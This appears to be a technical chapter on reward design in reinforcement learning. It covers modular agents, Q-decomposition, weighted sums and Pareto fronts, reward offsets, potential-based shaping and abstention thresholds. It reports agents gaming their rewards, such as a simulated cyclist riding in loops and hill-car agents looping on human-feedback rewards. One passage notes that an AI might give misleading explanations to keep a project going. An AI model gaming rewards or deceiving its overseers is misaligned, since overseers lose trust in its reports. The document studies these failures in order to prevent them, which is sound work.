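In the experiments so far, the skills mostly belonged to different situations. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests goals that compete for the agent's next move. The agent lives on a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. It has an internal level for each resource, like an animal's levels of food and water. All four levels start at 0.5, and the agent should raise them to 5 and keep them there.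 Every level falls by 0.004 per step and rises by the amount of its resource at the agent's new position. Staying in one corner therefore satisfies one need while the other three grow.

At each step the agent sees its four levels and the resources in the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, then moves in one of four directions. It has a single life of 30,000 steps, so it must learn while its levels run down.

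The researchers compared two versions of a deep Q-network, a value-based method. The single-network agent received one reward for reducing its overall need, calculated from all four levels. The modular agent had four smaller networks. Each received the same input as the single network, but its reward depended on only one level. To choose a move, the modular agent added the four networks' estimates for each direction and took the direction with the highest sum. Each agent had 1.09 million parameters, with 1,024 units per hidden layer in the single network and 500 in each module.

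Dulberg and colleagues first tuned the single network and then gave the modular agent the same settings, which if anything favoured the single network. Both used a discount factor of 0.5, the best value they found for the single network. To score each agent, they added up how far its four levels were from 5 and averaged that total over the second half of its life.

In the first test, Dulberg and colleagues varied how long the agents explored. Both agents began with random moves and shifted to the moves they estimated to be best over a period of 1 to 10,000 steps. After that, 1% of moves stayed random. The single network did better with longer periods. The length made little difference to the modular agent, which did as well as the best single networks or better even when the period was one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's choices provide exploration for the others.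 When the food module's estimates dominate, the agent goes to the food corner, and the water module gets data from a place where its own estimates would not have sent the agent. This also weakens the link between skill and data that Schaul and colleagues identified.

In the second test, halfway through training, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. Across 50 runs of each agent, the modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single network's other levels were disrupted and did not clearly recover. Before the change, the single network had also overshot its targets and taken longer to stabilise.

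The journal paper that followed, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends these results to various simulated environments. The modular agents coped with environments that changed over time and still kept their levels balanced as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes both results to the built-in exploration and to a more efficient internal representation of each need.

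The second test from 2022 is a weak comparison because the two agents' rewards differ in more than who receives them. The single network's reward is based on the square root of a sum of fourth powers, so one very large deviation shrinks the reward for correcting the others. Suppose three of the four levels are each off by 1 and the agent reduces one of those gaps to 0.9. The published formula gives a reward of about 0.10 if the fourth level is on target, but less than 0.001 if the fourth level is stuck at 20. The modules' rewards don't shrink at all. The single network may have done poorly because its reward had nearly vanished, and a fairer control would train it on the plain sum of the four modules' rewards.

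The exploration result has less of this weakness, but its scope is narrow. The single network explored only by making random moves. Longer random exploration closed part of the gap, and better methods, such as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, might have closed the rest. Dulberg and colleagues also compared the agents at only one size. McLean and colleagues found that larger critics help, and since a Q-network does the same job as a critic, a larger Q-network might help too, but the tasks and algorithms differ too much to be sure.

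A curiosity bonus can conflict with an agent's other goals. In *Intrinsic motivation with multi objective reinforcement learning* (2022), an agent that combined curiosity with its other rewards in a weighted sum explored too much and took needless risks. An agent that ranked its objectives by priority explored well while looking after itself. Some of the first agent's risk-taking may have come from the weight chosen for curiosity, though, rather than from the use of a weighted sum.

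### Adding estimates instead of rewards

Dulberg and colleagues trace their rule for combining modules to Q-decomposition, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars published in 2003. Each module has its own reward and learns its own estimate Qᵢ(s,a). A central step adds the estimates and picks the action with the highest sum, so the agent follows a single policy. MacGlashan and colleagues' value network, which has one output per component, applies much the same idea inside a single network.

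The result depends on what each module learns to predict. Suppose an agent can go to a shared spot that gives 6 units of food and 6 of water, or to a fork where it must choose between 10 units of food and 10 of water. Ordinary Q-learning trains each module as if that module would choose every later action, so the food and water modules each assign the fork a value of 10. The values sum to 20 for the fork and 12 for the shared spot, so the agent goes to the fork and collects only 10 units.

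Training each module on what the whole agent actually does next fixes this. If the agent always turns left at the fork, the food module learns to value the fork at 10 and the water module at 0. The values now sum to 10, so the agent correctly prefers the shared spot. In general, when every module estimates returns under the joint policy, the estimates add up to the return on the total reward. The modular agent then has the same best policy as a single network trained on the sum of the rewards.

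Dulberg and colleagues' modules used ordinary Q-learning, so their agent had no such guarantee. With γ = 0.5 the error is probably modest, because overestimates of distant rewards carry little weight. The error may even have helped the agent explore by making places with several rival attractions look better than they were.

When trained correctly, Q-decomposition learns a weighted sum, so it cannot enforce a cap on average breakages or put vases strictly first. It does give a clearer record of why the agent chose an action, and it simplifies each module's prediction problem where a need depends on only part of the situation.

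### Different rewards for different parts of an agent

Some AI safety researchers want to go further and train different parts of one agent on different rewards, without adding the rewards together. In a young songbird, for example, one part of the brain controls the notes and another decides how much time to spend practising. The first part should receive more reward when the song sounds better, but the second should receive more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, because that is when the bird most needs practice. If both parts received the second reward, the bird would learn to sing badly.

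A single reward could still produce a good singer. If the bird earned reward only for good songs and discounted the future very little, practice would increase its total reward by improving its later songs. But to learn this from experience, the bird would have to connect today's practice with a song that may be weeks away. The separate signal avoids this difficulty, but its designer must already know that practice is useful.

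In the safety version of this problem, an AI system designs a solar panel and explains its plans to people. If training rewards the explanations whenever the project succeeds, it may favour misleading ones that keep the project going. A separate reward for clear and honest explanation, unaffected by the project's success, would remove that incentive from the part of the system that chooses the words.

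If the planning part supplies the facts, training it on the project's success can still favour plans that withhold or distort those facts, so the part that explains the plan could be honest but wrong. A balance between parts that works in one environment may also fail when the environment changes or one part becomes much more capable. Supporters of the idea acknowledge that subsystems might learn to deceive or manipulate one another. If both parts share a network, their updates still change the same parameters, so gradient conflict returns.

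### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments trained a language model, but the distinction between different states and the same state still applies. A mathematics problem and a programming task are different prompts, and one policy can answer both well. A partly dangerous request forces a choice between helpfulness and caution within a single answer. The language-consistency reward that slightly lowered coding scores in the DeepSeek-R1 work is less clear-cut. An answer can have both consistent language and correct code, so the loss could come from either shared parameters or a real trade-off.

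Language models can also have a version of the plateau problem. GRPO compares answers to a task only with one another, so if every answer to a hard programming task fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Meanwhile, updates from easier mathematics problems continue to change the shared parameters. Earlier training on text makes total failure less common than for an agent that starts from scratch, but it can still happen on the hardest tasks.

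Schaul and colleagues propose training a separate network for each component on the same fixed data, a check that a developer could adapt here. If a model trained only on code does much better at code than the shared model, sharing is hurting the shared model's performance on code, and a larger model or a different mixture of tasks may help. The check works less well for helpfulness and caution, because a model trained only to be helpful never has to refuse and so will always look better on helpfulness.

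## What trade-off do given reward sizes produce?

The delivery robot's short route is worth 6 − 0.1P and its long route is worth 2 − 0.01P, where P is the penalty for breaking a vase. The routes are equally good when

6 − 0.1P = 2 − 0.01P, which gives P = 4/0.09 ≈ 44.4

With any smaller penalty, the policy with the highest return always takes the short route. With a larger penalty, up to P = 200, it always takes the long route, and above 200 it stays docked. Penalties of 5 and 40 therefore produce the same behaviour, which breaks an average of one vase every ten trips. Raising the penalty from 40 to 50 switches the best policy to the long route and cuts breakages by a factor of ten.

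A designer who tunes the penalty P by trial and error might raise it from 5 to 40, see no change, and wrongly conclude that it has no effect on this robot.

The threshold is the number of extra steps it takes to prevent one breakage. The long route takes 4 more steps and prevents 0.09 breakages per trip, so the threshold is 4/0.09 = 44.4 steps. Each step subtracts 1 point, so the best policy takes up to P extra steps to prevent one breakage. The designer chooses P, but the threshold depends on the building's layout and can change while the reward stays the same. If new furniture lengthens the long route to 9 steps, the threshold rises to 5/0.09 = 55.6, and a robot trained there with P = 50 should take the short route.

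Behaviour changes more gradually when the robot has more options. Suppose it can drive at any speed, and the chance of a breakage on a trip of n steps is 0.1/n. With a breakage penalty of P, its expected return is 10 − n − 0.1P/n, which is highest at n = √(0.1P). A penalty of 40 gives trips of 2 steps with a 5% risk, and a penalty of 160 gives trips of 4 steps with a 2.5% risk. The designer therefore has to quadruple the penalty to halve the breakages.

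Raising the penalty P cannot make the best policy break more vases on average, whether behaviour changes abruptly or gradually. If policy A is best at one penalty and policy B breaks more vases on average, raising the penalty reduces B's expected reward by more than A's, so B cannot become the best policy. If a robot breaks more vases on average after the designer raises P and retrains it, training therefore did not find the best policy at one or both settings.

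Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the best achievable return changes smoothly with the reward even where the best policy jumps. As P rises from 44 to 45, the robot's best return falls from 1.60 to 1.55, while its expected breakages drop from 0.1 to 0.01. Near a tie between policies, a small error in the reward lowers the return very little but can greatly change how many vases the robot breaks. Most small errors are far from a tie and don't change the best policy. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), an agent on a line receives a reward of c times its position. Changing c doesn't affect the best policy unless c crosses zero, when the agent should reverse direction.

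A bonus for acting randomly removes the jump. If the bonus has a weight of 1 and applies only to the choice of route, the robot takes the long route on a share of its trips equal to

1/(1 + e^(4 − 0.09P))

The figure is 40% at P = 40 and 62% at P = 50. In exchange for this smoothness, the robot often takes the worse route. Xu proves the general result and also uses the theory to explain sudden changes in language models, but the evidence for that explanation is less rigorous. In one case, researchers changed the mixture of training data and saw large shifts in what the model could do. Xu concedes that nobody knows whether the new mixture changed the reward a little or a lot.

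### Why the largest number need not be the top priority

When an agent chooses between two options, the effect of each reward component depends on how much its expected total differs between them. At P = 40, the penalty for breaking a vase is 40 times the penalty for a step. But the routes differ by 0.09 expected breakages and 4 steps, so vases contribute 3.6 points to the comparison and steps contribute 4. The delivery reward of 10 contributes nothing because the robot delivers the parcel on either route, so it affects only whether the robot goes out at all.

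A small per-token penalty can add up to more than the reward for a correct answer. Xu describes a language model that earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.0003 points for each token by which the answer missed a length stated in the prompt. A miss of 1,000 tokens deducts 0.3 points, and a miss of 3,334 tokens deducts more than a correct answer earns. Xu calls the length term a tie-breaker between equally correct answers, which is true for small misses, but for long chains of reasoning it competes with correctness. The competition did no visible harm in this case. The model learned to keep to the requested lengths and got more answers right than a baseline with a hard token limit.

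Rewards that add up over time can also far outweigh a one-off penalty. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the rewards of several simulated driving systems, including CIRL. Every tenth of a second, CIRL's car receives a reward equal to its speed in km/h, and it loses 100 for hitting another vehicle. At 60 km/h it gains 600 per second, so a sixth of a second's driving offsets the collision penalty. The car also loses 100 for every tenth of a second in the opposite lane, so it loses as much in one second there as in ten collisions.

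But a collision also ends the episode, which forfeits another 18,000 points if it happens halfway through a one-kilometre trip. A designer who looked only at the list of penalties would miss nearly all of the points lost in a crash.

Discounting gives later rewards and penalties less weight. Suppose the delivery robot can save 4 steps by crossing a wet floor, but the water damages a wheel, which leads to a penalty of 50 a hundred steps later. With γ = 0.99, that penalty counts for 50 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 when the robot chooses its route, so it goes around. With γ = 0.95, the penalty counts for only about 0.3, so the robot drives across.

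The discount factor applies once per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. Two of the systems that Knox and colleagues list used 0.99, one with steps of 33 milliseconds and the other with steps of 2 seconds. A reward loses half its weight after 2.3 seconds in the first system and after more than two minutes in the second. CIRL used 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a collision five seconds away counts for about half a point instead of 100. If the robot's designer halves the step but leaves the delay penalty at 1 per step, the penalty for each second of delay doubles.

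Rare events have little effect on the network's choices unless their penalties are very large. If one route makes a fall down the stairs 0.1 percentage points more likely, a penalty of 1,000 for falling lowers that route's expected reward by only 1 point, the same as the penalty for one extra step.

Components can also overlap, as in a driving reward described by Knox and colleagues that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, and so counts damage to the car twice. A goal with no component has a weight of zero, so the best policy will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere. A car that earns points for progress and none for comfort will probably accelerate and brake hard. Xu cites a similar case in which researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to reason, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but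 the share of answers that met all the user's other constraints, such as length or format, fell from 16.0% to 10.5%.

### Crash rates in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues used exchange rates to check reward functions without training anything. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return of three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until it crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place.

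People would presumably rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash. In seven of the nine reward functions, the crash had the higher return. With CIRL's reward, for example, Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 36,000 for arriving, 16,900 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked.

Arriving safely scored higher than crashing in every case, so these rewards do not make crashing attractive in itself. A car that can lower its risk at little loss of reward will still do so. The flaw matters when the car cannot lower its risk, for instance in heavy snow. Driving then has a higher return than staying parked even if a crash is certain.

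For the other two reward functions, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. This is the indifference point, and it comes from solving

G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

for p, the probability of arriving. In their worked example the returns are −5 for staying parked, 10 for arriving and −10 for crashing, so p = 0.25, or one arrival for every three crashes. Each crash happens halfway through a trip, so the distance driven per crash is

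(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

With trips of 1 km, that is 0.83 km. Any policy that drives further between crashes has a higher expected return than staying parked.

One of the two reward functions belonged to a system for crossing intersections. Its car lost 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and it earned 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of −1 for staying parked, 0.8 for crossing and −10.1 for crashing. With a trip of about 20 metres, the indifference point is 0.11 km per collision. The other was LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, with an indifference point of 1.02 km. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which does not fit this result. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which does.)

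They compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. They used the age group with the fewest collisions per kilometre (50 to 60), the group with the most (16 and 17), and a rough estimate for drunk drivers of 16 and 17, whose risk they took to be 37 times higher. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenagers'. Even with LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers scores higher by driving than by staying parked. This implies that the drunk teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per collision.

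The comparison is rough because police records miss many minor collisions, one of the nine systems was for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues had to estimate several speeds and trip lengths. These problems could not plausibly explain a 2,000-fold difference.

But the indifference point is sensitive to details unrelated to collisions, such as the time limit. In the intersection task, a parked car loses points until time runs out, and Knox and colleagues assumed a limit of 20 seconds. The harder version of the task allowed 60 seconds. With that limit, staying parked would return −3, and the indifference point would fall to about 0.05 km if the other estimates stayed the same. A longer time limit therefore lets driving score better than staying parked even with more frequent crashes, which the reward's designers probably didn't intend.

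With the 20-second limit, raising the indifference point to 2,000 km would require a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. Knox and colleagues accept that, with a penalty that large, a car that still drives badly can learn to stay parked. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

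Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every component of the reward in money instead. Governments already do this for some of the hardest cases. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to weigh small changes in risk against costs. For the delivery robot, if a vase costs $60 and each step of delay costs its owner 50 cents, P should be 120 steps. Some components are harder to convert. Breaking a traffic law can bring fines, lost time or prison, and it also harms other people.

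### What a weighted sum cannot select

Suppose the robot finds a middle route that takes 6 steps and has a 7% chance of breaking a vase, so it is worth 4 − 0.07P. This route is not the best choice at any penalty P, even though an owner could reasonably want it because it is faster than the long route and safer than the short one. It comes closest at P = 44.4, where it is worth 0.89 and the other two are each worth 1.56. If its risk were 4% instead, it would be the best route for any penalty between about 33 and 67.

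One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. None of the robot's three routes dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front even when the middle route has a 7% risk.

Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals. With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). At least one weight is 0.5 or more, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5 and the balanced policy never wins. On a graph of the two scores, the balanced policy lies below the line joining the other two, in a dent in the Pareto front. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) notes that weighted sums cannot select policies in such regions.

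*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that weighted sums can reach every point on the Pareto front, because the set of achievable average returns is convex. Both this result and the seemingly contrary claim above are right, because they are about different sets of policies. If the agent may toss a coin at the start of each episode to choose between the two extreme policies, it averages (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). So (4, 4) is no longer on the front once such mixtures count as policies and only averages matter.

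*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when the front is convex, every policy on it is optimal for some weights. However, other policies may be optimal for the same weights. In the example, equal weights give a total of 5 to both extremes and to every mixture of them, so training may end at any of these. With any other weights, only one extreme is optimal, so no weights make (5, 5) the only optimum.

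Designers can still use weighted sums to map much of the front. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) defines the convex coverage set as a minimal set of policies that includes a best policy for each possible weighting. If the dock is left out, the set for the robot with a 7% middle route contains only the short and long routes.

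### Balance on average or in every episode

Whether a coin toss is an acceptable substitute for the balanced policy depends on what the owner wants to balance. Suppose the owner's utility u is the lower of the two scores. The owner can apply u to a policy with random results in two ways.

The utility of average returns, u(E[G]), averages each score over many episodes and then applies u. The coin toss averages (5, 5), so its utility is 5, which is higher than the balanced policy's 4.

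We calculate the average utility of returns, E[u(G)], by applying u to each episode's return and then averaging the results. Every episode of the coin toss ends in (10, 0) or (0, 10), so the coin toss has an average utility of 0, and the balanced policy is better with 4.

With a weighted sum the two methods always agree, but they can differ once the utility has a limit, a threshold or a curve.

Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark for methods with several goals, shows both problems. A submarine receives a time reward of −1 per step and can collect one of ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. In the original version, the nearest treasure has a value of 1 and takes 1 step to reach, and the richest has a value of 124 and takes 19 steps. All ten are on the Pareto front of deterministic policies, but the other eight lie in a concave part of the front, so maximizing a weighted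 sum leads only to the nearest or the richest. If each unit of treasure is worth less than 18/123 ≈ 0.146 steps, the best policy goes to the nearest treasure, and above that value it goes to the richest.

Suppose the submarine has air for 14 steps. The best treasure within that range is worth 50, and no choice of reward weights leads the submarine to it. Alternating between the two extremes averages 10 steps and 62.5 units of treasure, which is both faster and more valuable. But on half of its trips the submarine stays out for 19 steps and runs out of air, so this policy is acceptable only if the limit applies to the average rather than to each trip.

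In a less dramatic version from Knox and colleagues, a car earns points for the share of its route that it completes. One taxi service always drops passengers off halfway, and another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, so a reward for progress doesn't distinguish them. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the service that cancels. A utility that scores each trip 1 if completed and 0 otherwise gives the cancelling service an average of 0.5 and the other service 0.

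The right method depends on the task. If Anna and Ben collect parcels all year, a robot can treat both fairly by serving one of them each day, so the utility of averages makes sense. If each episode is one patient's treatment, a good average doesn't help a patient with a bad result. The choice also affects training, since a utility of averages generally requires the changing weights of Skalse and Abate's method.

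### Networks that take the weights as an input

An owner who is unsure about P might prefer to choose from several policies. The most direct approach is to train a separate policy for each weighting, but this repeats a lot of work because policies for similar weights usually need similar skills. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) also notes that keeping a large collection of policies can take a lot of memory and computation.

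The alternative is to train one network that also takes the weights as input, so that it computes π(a|s,w), the probability of each action given the state and the weights. The algorithm typically draws new weights at random at the start of each training episode, gives them to the network, and uses them to combine the reward components. After training, the user can change the weights without retraining the network.

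Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a particle that had to travel 90 units along a line. It lost 1 point for every step before arrival and lost points for fuel in proportion to its acceleration. Because Friedman and Fontaine knew the reward formula, they could store each step several times, each time with different weights and the reward those weights would have given. The network could then learn about many trade-offs from a single step.

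As the weight on time rose, the particle arrived sooner and burned more fuel, as it should. The network was close to the best possible policy, but it saved fuel by accelerating more gently, whereas the best policy accelerates hard, coasts and then brakes hard. With no weight on time, the best policy is not to move at all. The network instead kept applying a small acceleration, which wasted some fuel without ever bringing the particle to the goal.

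More recent systems apply the idea to harder problems. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) describes a single policy for controlling a humanoid robot, with weights that the user can change at test time. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether changing the weights changes behaviour as intended. They used a policy-gradient method to train agents to play Tetris, Snake and a team battle game. The critic predicts each reward component separately, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one and combines the advantages using the current weights.

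They then ran the best agent for each game with 30 evenly spaced weightings. For each component, they measured the rank correlation between its weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means that the return always rose as the weight increased, and −1 means that it always fell.

| Game | Component | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
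| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Death | 0.96 |
| Snake | Food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Corpses | −0.66 |
| Battle game | Experience points | 0.74 |
| Battle game | Death | 0.52 |
| Battle game | Towers | 0.06 |

In Tetris the weights worked well. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues moved all the weight to rotation in the middle of a game, the agent soon began rotating pieces much more often. In Snake, raising the weight on corpses tended to lower the return from them. The researchers suggest that the design of the reward, the training or the environment could be the cause. For a perfect learner, though, raising one weight while the others keep their proportions can never lower that component's return, so a strong negative correlation suggests a problem with training. Low positive correlations are harder to interpret, because if behaviour changes only at a few thresholds, as with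 the robot's routes, even a perfect learner will behave the same across wide ranges of weights.

The usual measures of success can hide such failures. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two of these measures, hypervolume, which is how much of the space of possible results the agent's policies dominate, and expected utility, which averages their performance over a sample of weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues explain that the usual formula for expected utility takes the agent's best result for each weighting, regardless of which weights the network received when it produced that result. In the battle game, an agent that could not see the weights scored 2.31 on expected utility, while the agent that could see them scored 1.69. The first agent may well have played better, but its owner could not have changed its priorities by changing the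 weights.

A different utility can remove the jumps. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a smooth Tchebycheff function, which roughly scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the extreme policies each fall short by 10 on one goal, while the balanced policy falls short by only 6. Kubo and colleagues prove that in small worlds, under mild conditions, each setting of the weights has exactly one best set of average returns, and that this set changes continuously with the weights.

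The result concerns average returns, so the best policy may be a mixture. In the example, choosing between the two extreme policies by coin toss falls short by only 5 on average and beats the balanced policy. An owner who needs balance in every episode would have to apply the utility to each episode's returns rather than to the average.

Someone also has to choose the weights, and the indifference test that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards works equally well on weights that a user sets after training. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system learns policies for many possible utilities, runs one and explains the choice. An overseer then reviews the results and revises the utility or the set of policies, both at regular intervals and after accidents.

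## How does the balance of reward and punishment change behaviour?

Suppose the delivery robot's designer adds 1 to the reward for every step, only to avoid working with negative numbers. The robot used to lose 1 point per step and now loses nothing, so the change removes the penalty for delay. The short route is now worth 10 − 0.1P instead of 6 − 0.1P, and the long route is worth 10 − 0.01P instead of 2 − 0.01P. This makes the long route better at any vase penalty P above zero, not just above 44.4.

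Adding a constant k to the reward at every step changes the return of a T-step episode by k·T when γ = 1. If every episode lasts 20 steps, with the robot idling once it has delivered the parcel, every policy gains 20k and the ranking stays the same. With discounting, the gain is k·(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), which is also the same for every policy. In a discounted task that never ends, every policy gains k/(1 − γ). But if the agent can affect when the episode ends, a positive k favours longer episodes and a negative k favours shorter ones.

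An agent might receive a reward of 0.2 per step for up to 100 steps, or a bonus of 10 for finishing the task, which ends the episode. Finishing at once gives a return of 10, and never finishing gives 20. The best policy is to wait and finish at the last step, for a return of about 30, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left may never finish. A bonus of 25 would make finishing at once better than never finishing, but the agent would still gain by delaying. If the bonus is 10 and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, waiting one more step is better only if 0.2 + 10γ is more than 10, so the agent should finish at once if γ is below 0.98.

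Step penalties can cause the opposite problem. If an agent loses 1 per step and gets no reward for finishing, walking the last ten steps returns −10. Falling down the stairs, which ends the episode immediately with a penalty of 5, returns −5. With a finishing reward of B, falling is better whenever more than B + 5 steps remain. For the delivery robot, where B = 10, that means more than 15 steps. A skilled robot is never that far from the customer, but one early in training might wander for 40 steps per delivery, and it would get a higher return by falling.

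Step penalties suit tasks that the agent should finish, and step rewards suit tasks where failure ends the episode, such as balancing a pole. When a language model receives one score per answer, adding a constant to every score is harmless, and GRPO removes the constant by subtracting the group's average. Adding a constant for every token would favour longer answers if the constant is positive and shorter answers if it is negative.

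### Loops that collect reward

An agent can also avoid finishing by going round in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. Because the goal was hard to find by chance, they added rewards for progress towards it, a technique called shaping. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the progress reward on every lap. This can happen whenever the reward for approaching the goal exceeds the penalty for moving away. If a metre of progress earns 1 point and a metre of retreat loses nothing, a loop that takes the cyclist 10 metres closer and back earns 10 points per lap.

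People who train agents by hand can create such loops without writing a formula. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents whose trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. They first looked at 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a weak car up a steep hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines per game.

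With γ = 1 and no time limit, a loop with a positive total reward has an infinite return, so no reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to the feedback of each of the 19 hill-car trainers, then trained new agents on these models with different discount factors, stopping each episode after 400 steps. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance at the task, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. All 19 agents collected more predicted reward with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, even though they did worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents, and all five were going round in loops.

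The 19 trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, so they might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each taught a simulated robot to cross a small maze, with γ chosen at random. Success again fell as γ rose. Two thirds of the trainers gave mostly positive reward, but 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a loop with a positive total reward, so these loops were common even when feedback was mostly negative. Some trainers evidently tried to adapt. One whose agent used γ = 0.9 said that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked".

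People probably press the key to approve of the latest move rather than to say how much a whole trip is worth. The agent treats feedback this way when γ = 0, which is probably why that setting worked best. But the agent then learns which moves the trainer approves of without learning the trainer's goal, so it may get stuck if someone blocks the usual path.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, treated the task as continuing instead, so that reaching the goal no longer cut the agent off from future reward. This reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, even for agents that looked far ahead. But the problem came back when the algorithm updated its estimates more often for states near the agent than for distant ones.

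### Shaping that cannot create a loop

Designers who write their own shaping rewards can rule out profitable loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the agent a shaping reward based on a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state. The potential might be the distance to the goal with a minus sign, or the number of subgoals already reached. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

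F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum, the potential of every state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, however long the episode is. If Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

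Suppose the delivery robot starts 8 metres from the customer and the potential is minus the distance. With γ = 1, the robot earns 1 for each metre closer and loses 1 for each metre further away, so driving in a circle earns nothing in total. With γ = 0.99, standing still 8 metres away earns −0.99·8 + 8 = 0.08 per step. Idling still has no advantage, because the discounted total for standing there forever is 0.08/0.01 = 8, the same as the shaping gives for a completed delivery.

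Ng and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential and however the environment behaves. They also prove that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that keep the optimal policies the same in a given environment.

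The theorem also explains the effect of adding a constant k to the reward at every step. In an endless task with γ below 1, this is the same as shaping with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) everywhere. In a task that ends, the potential must be 0 at the end, so the constant no longer fits the formula.

If the designer sets the potential to minus the distance to the customer everywhere, including the foot of the stairs, a robot that falls down the stairs 2 metres from the customer keeps 6 points of shaping reward, while a robot that stays docked gets none. The shaping would then reward a failed trip more than no trip.

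The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in speed. The main advantage was that the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, which helps a designer who doesn't know the right size. Shaping also can't repair a bad reward. If the agent's best strategy under the original reward is to dawdle and collect 0.2 per step, that is still its best strategy after shaping.

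In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017) study reward shaping for agents with a reward vector. If each goal's shaping uses its own potential, every policy's returns from a given start shift by the same vector, so the shape of the Pareto front doesn't change. A designer who has set a minimum return for some goal must shift that minimum by the same amount as the goal's returns, or measure the returns without the shaping.

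### When to answer and when to abstain

The balance of reward and punishment also determines how confident an agent should be before it acts. Suppose a language model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for saying "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. If its answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p)·c

This is above 0 when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. With c = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with c = 9 it is 90%. With c = 0, a wrong answer loses nothing, so the model should always answer. When the answer is certain to be right, the model should give it however large the penalty is.

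The signs of the scores don't matter here, because every attempt receives exactly one score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for right, abstaining and wrong give the same 50% threshold as 1, 0 and −1. In general the threshold is (abstain − wrong)/(right − wrong), so it depends only on how far the score for abstaining lies above the score for a wrong answer, as a share of the whole range.

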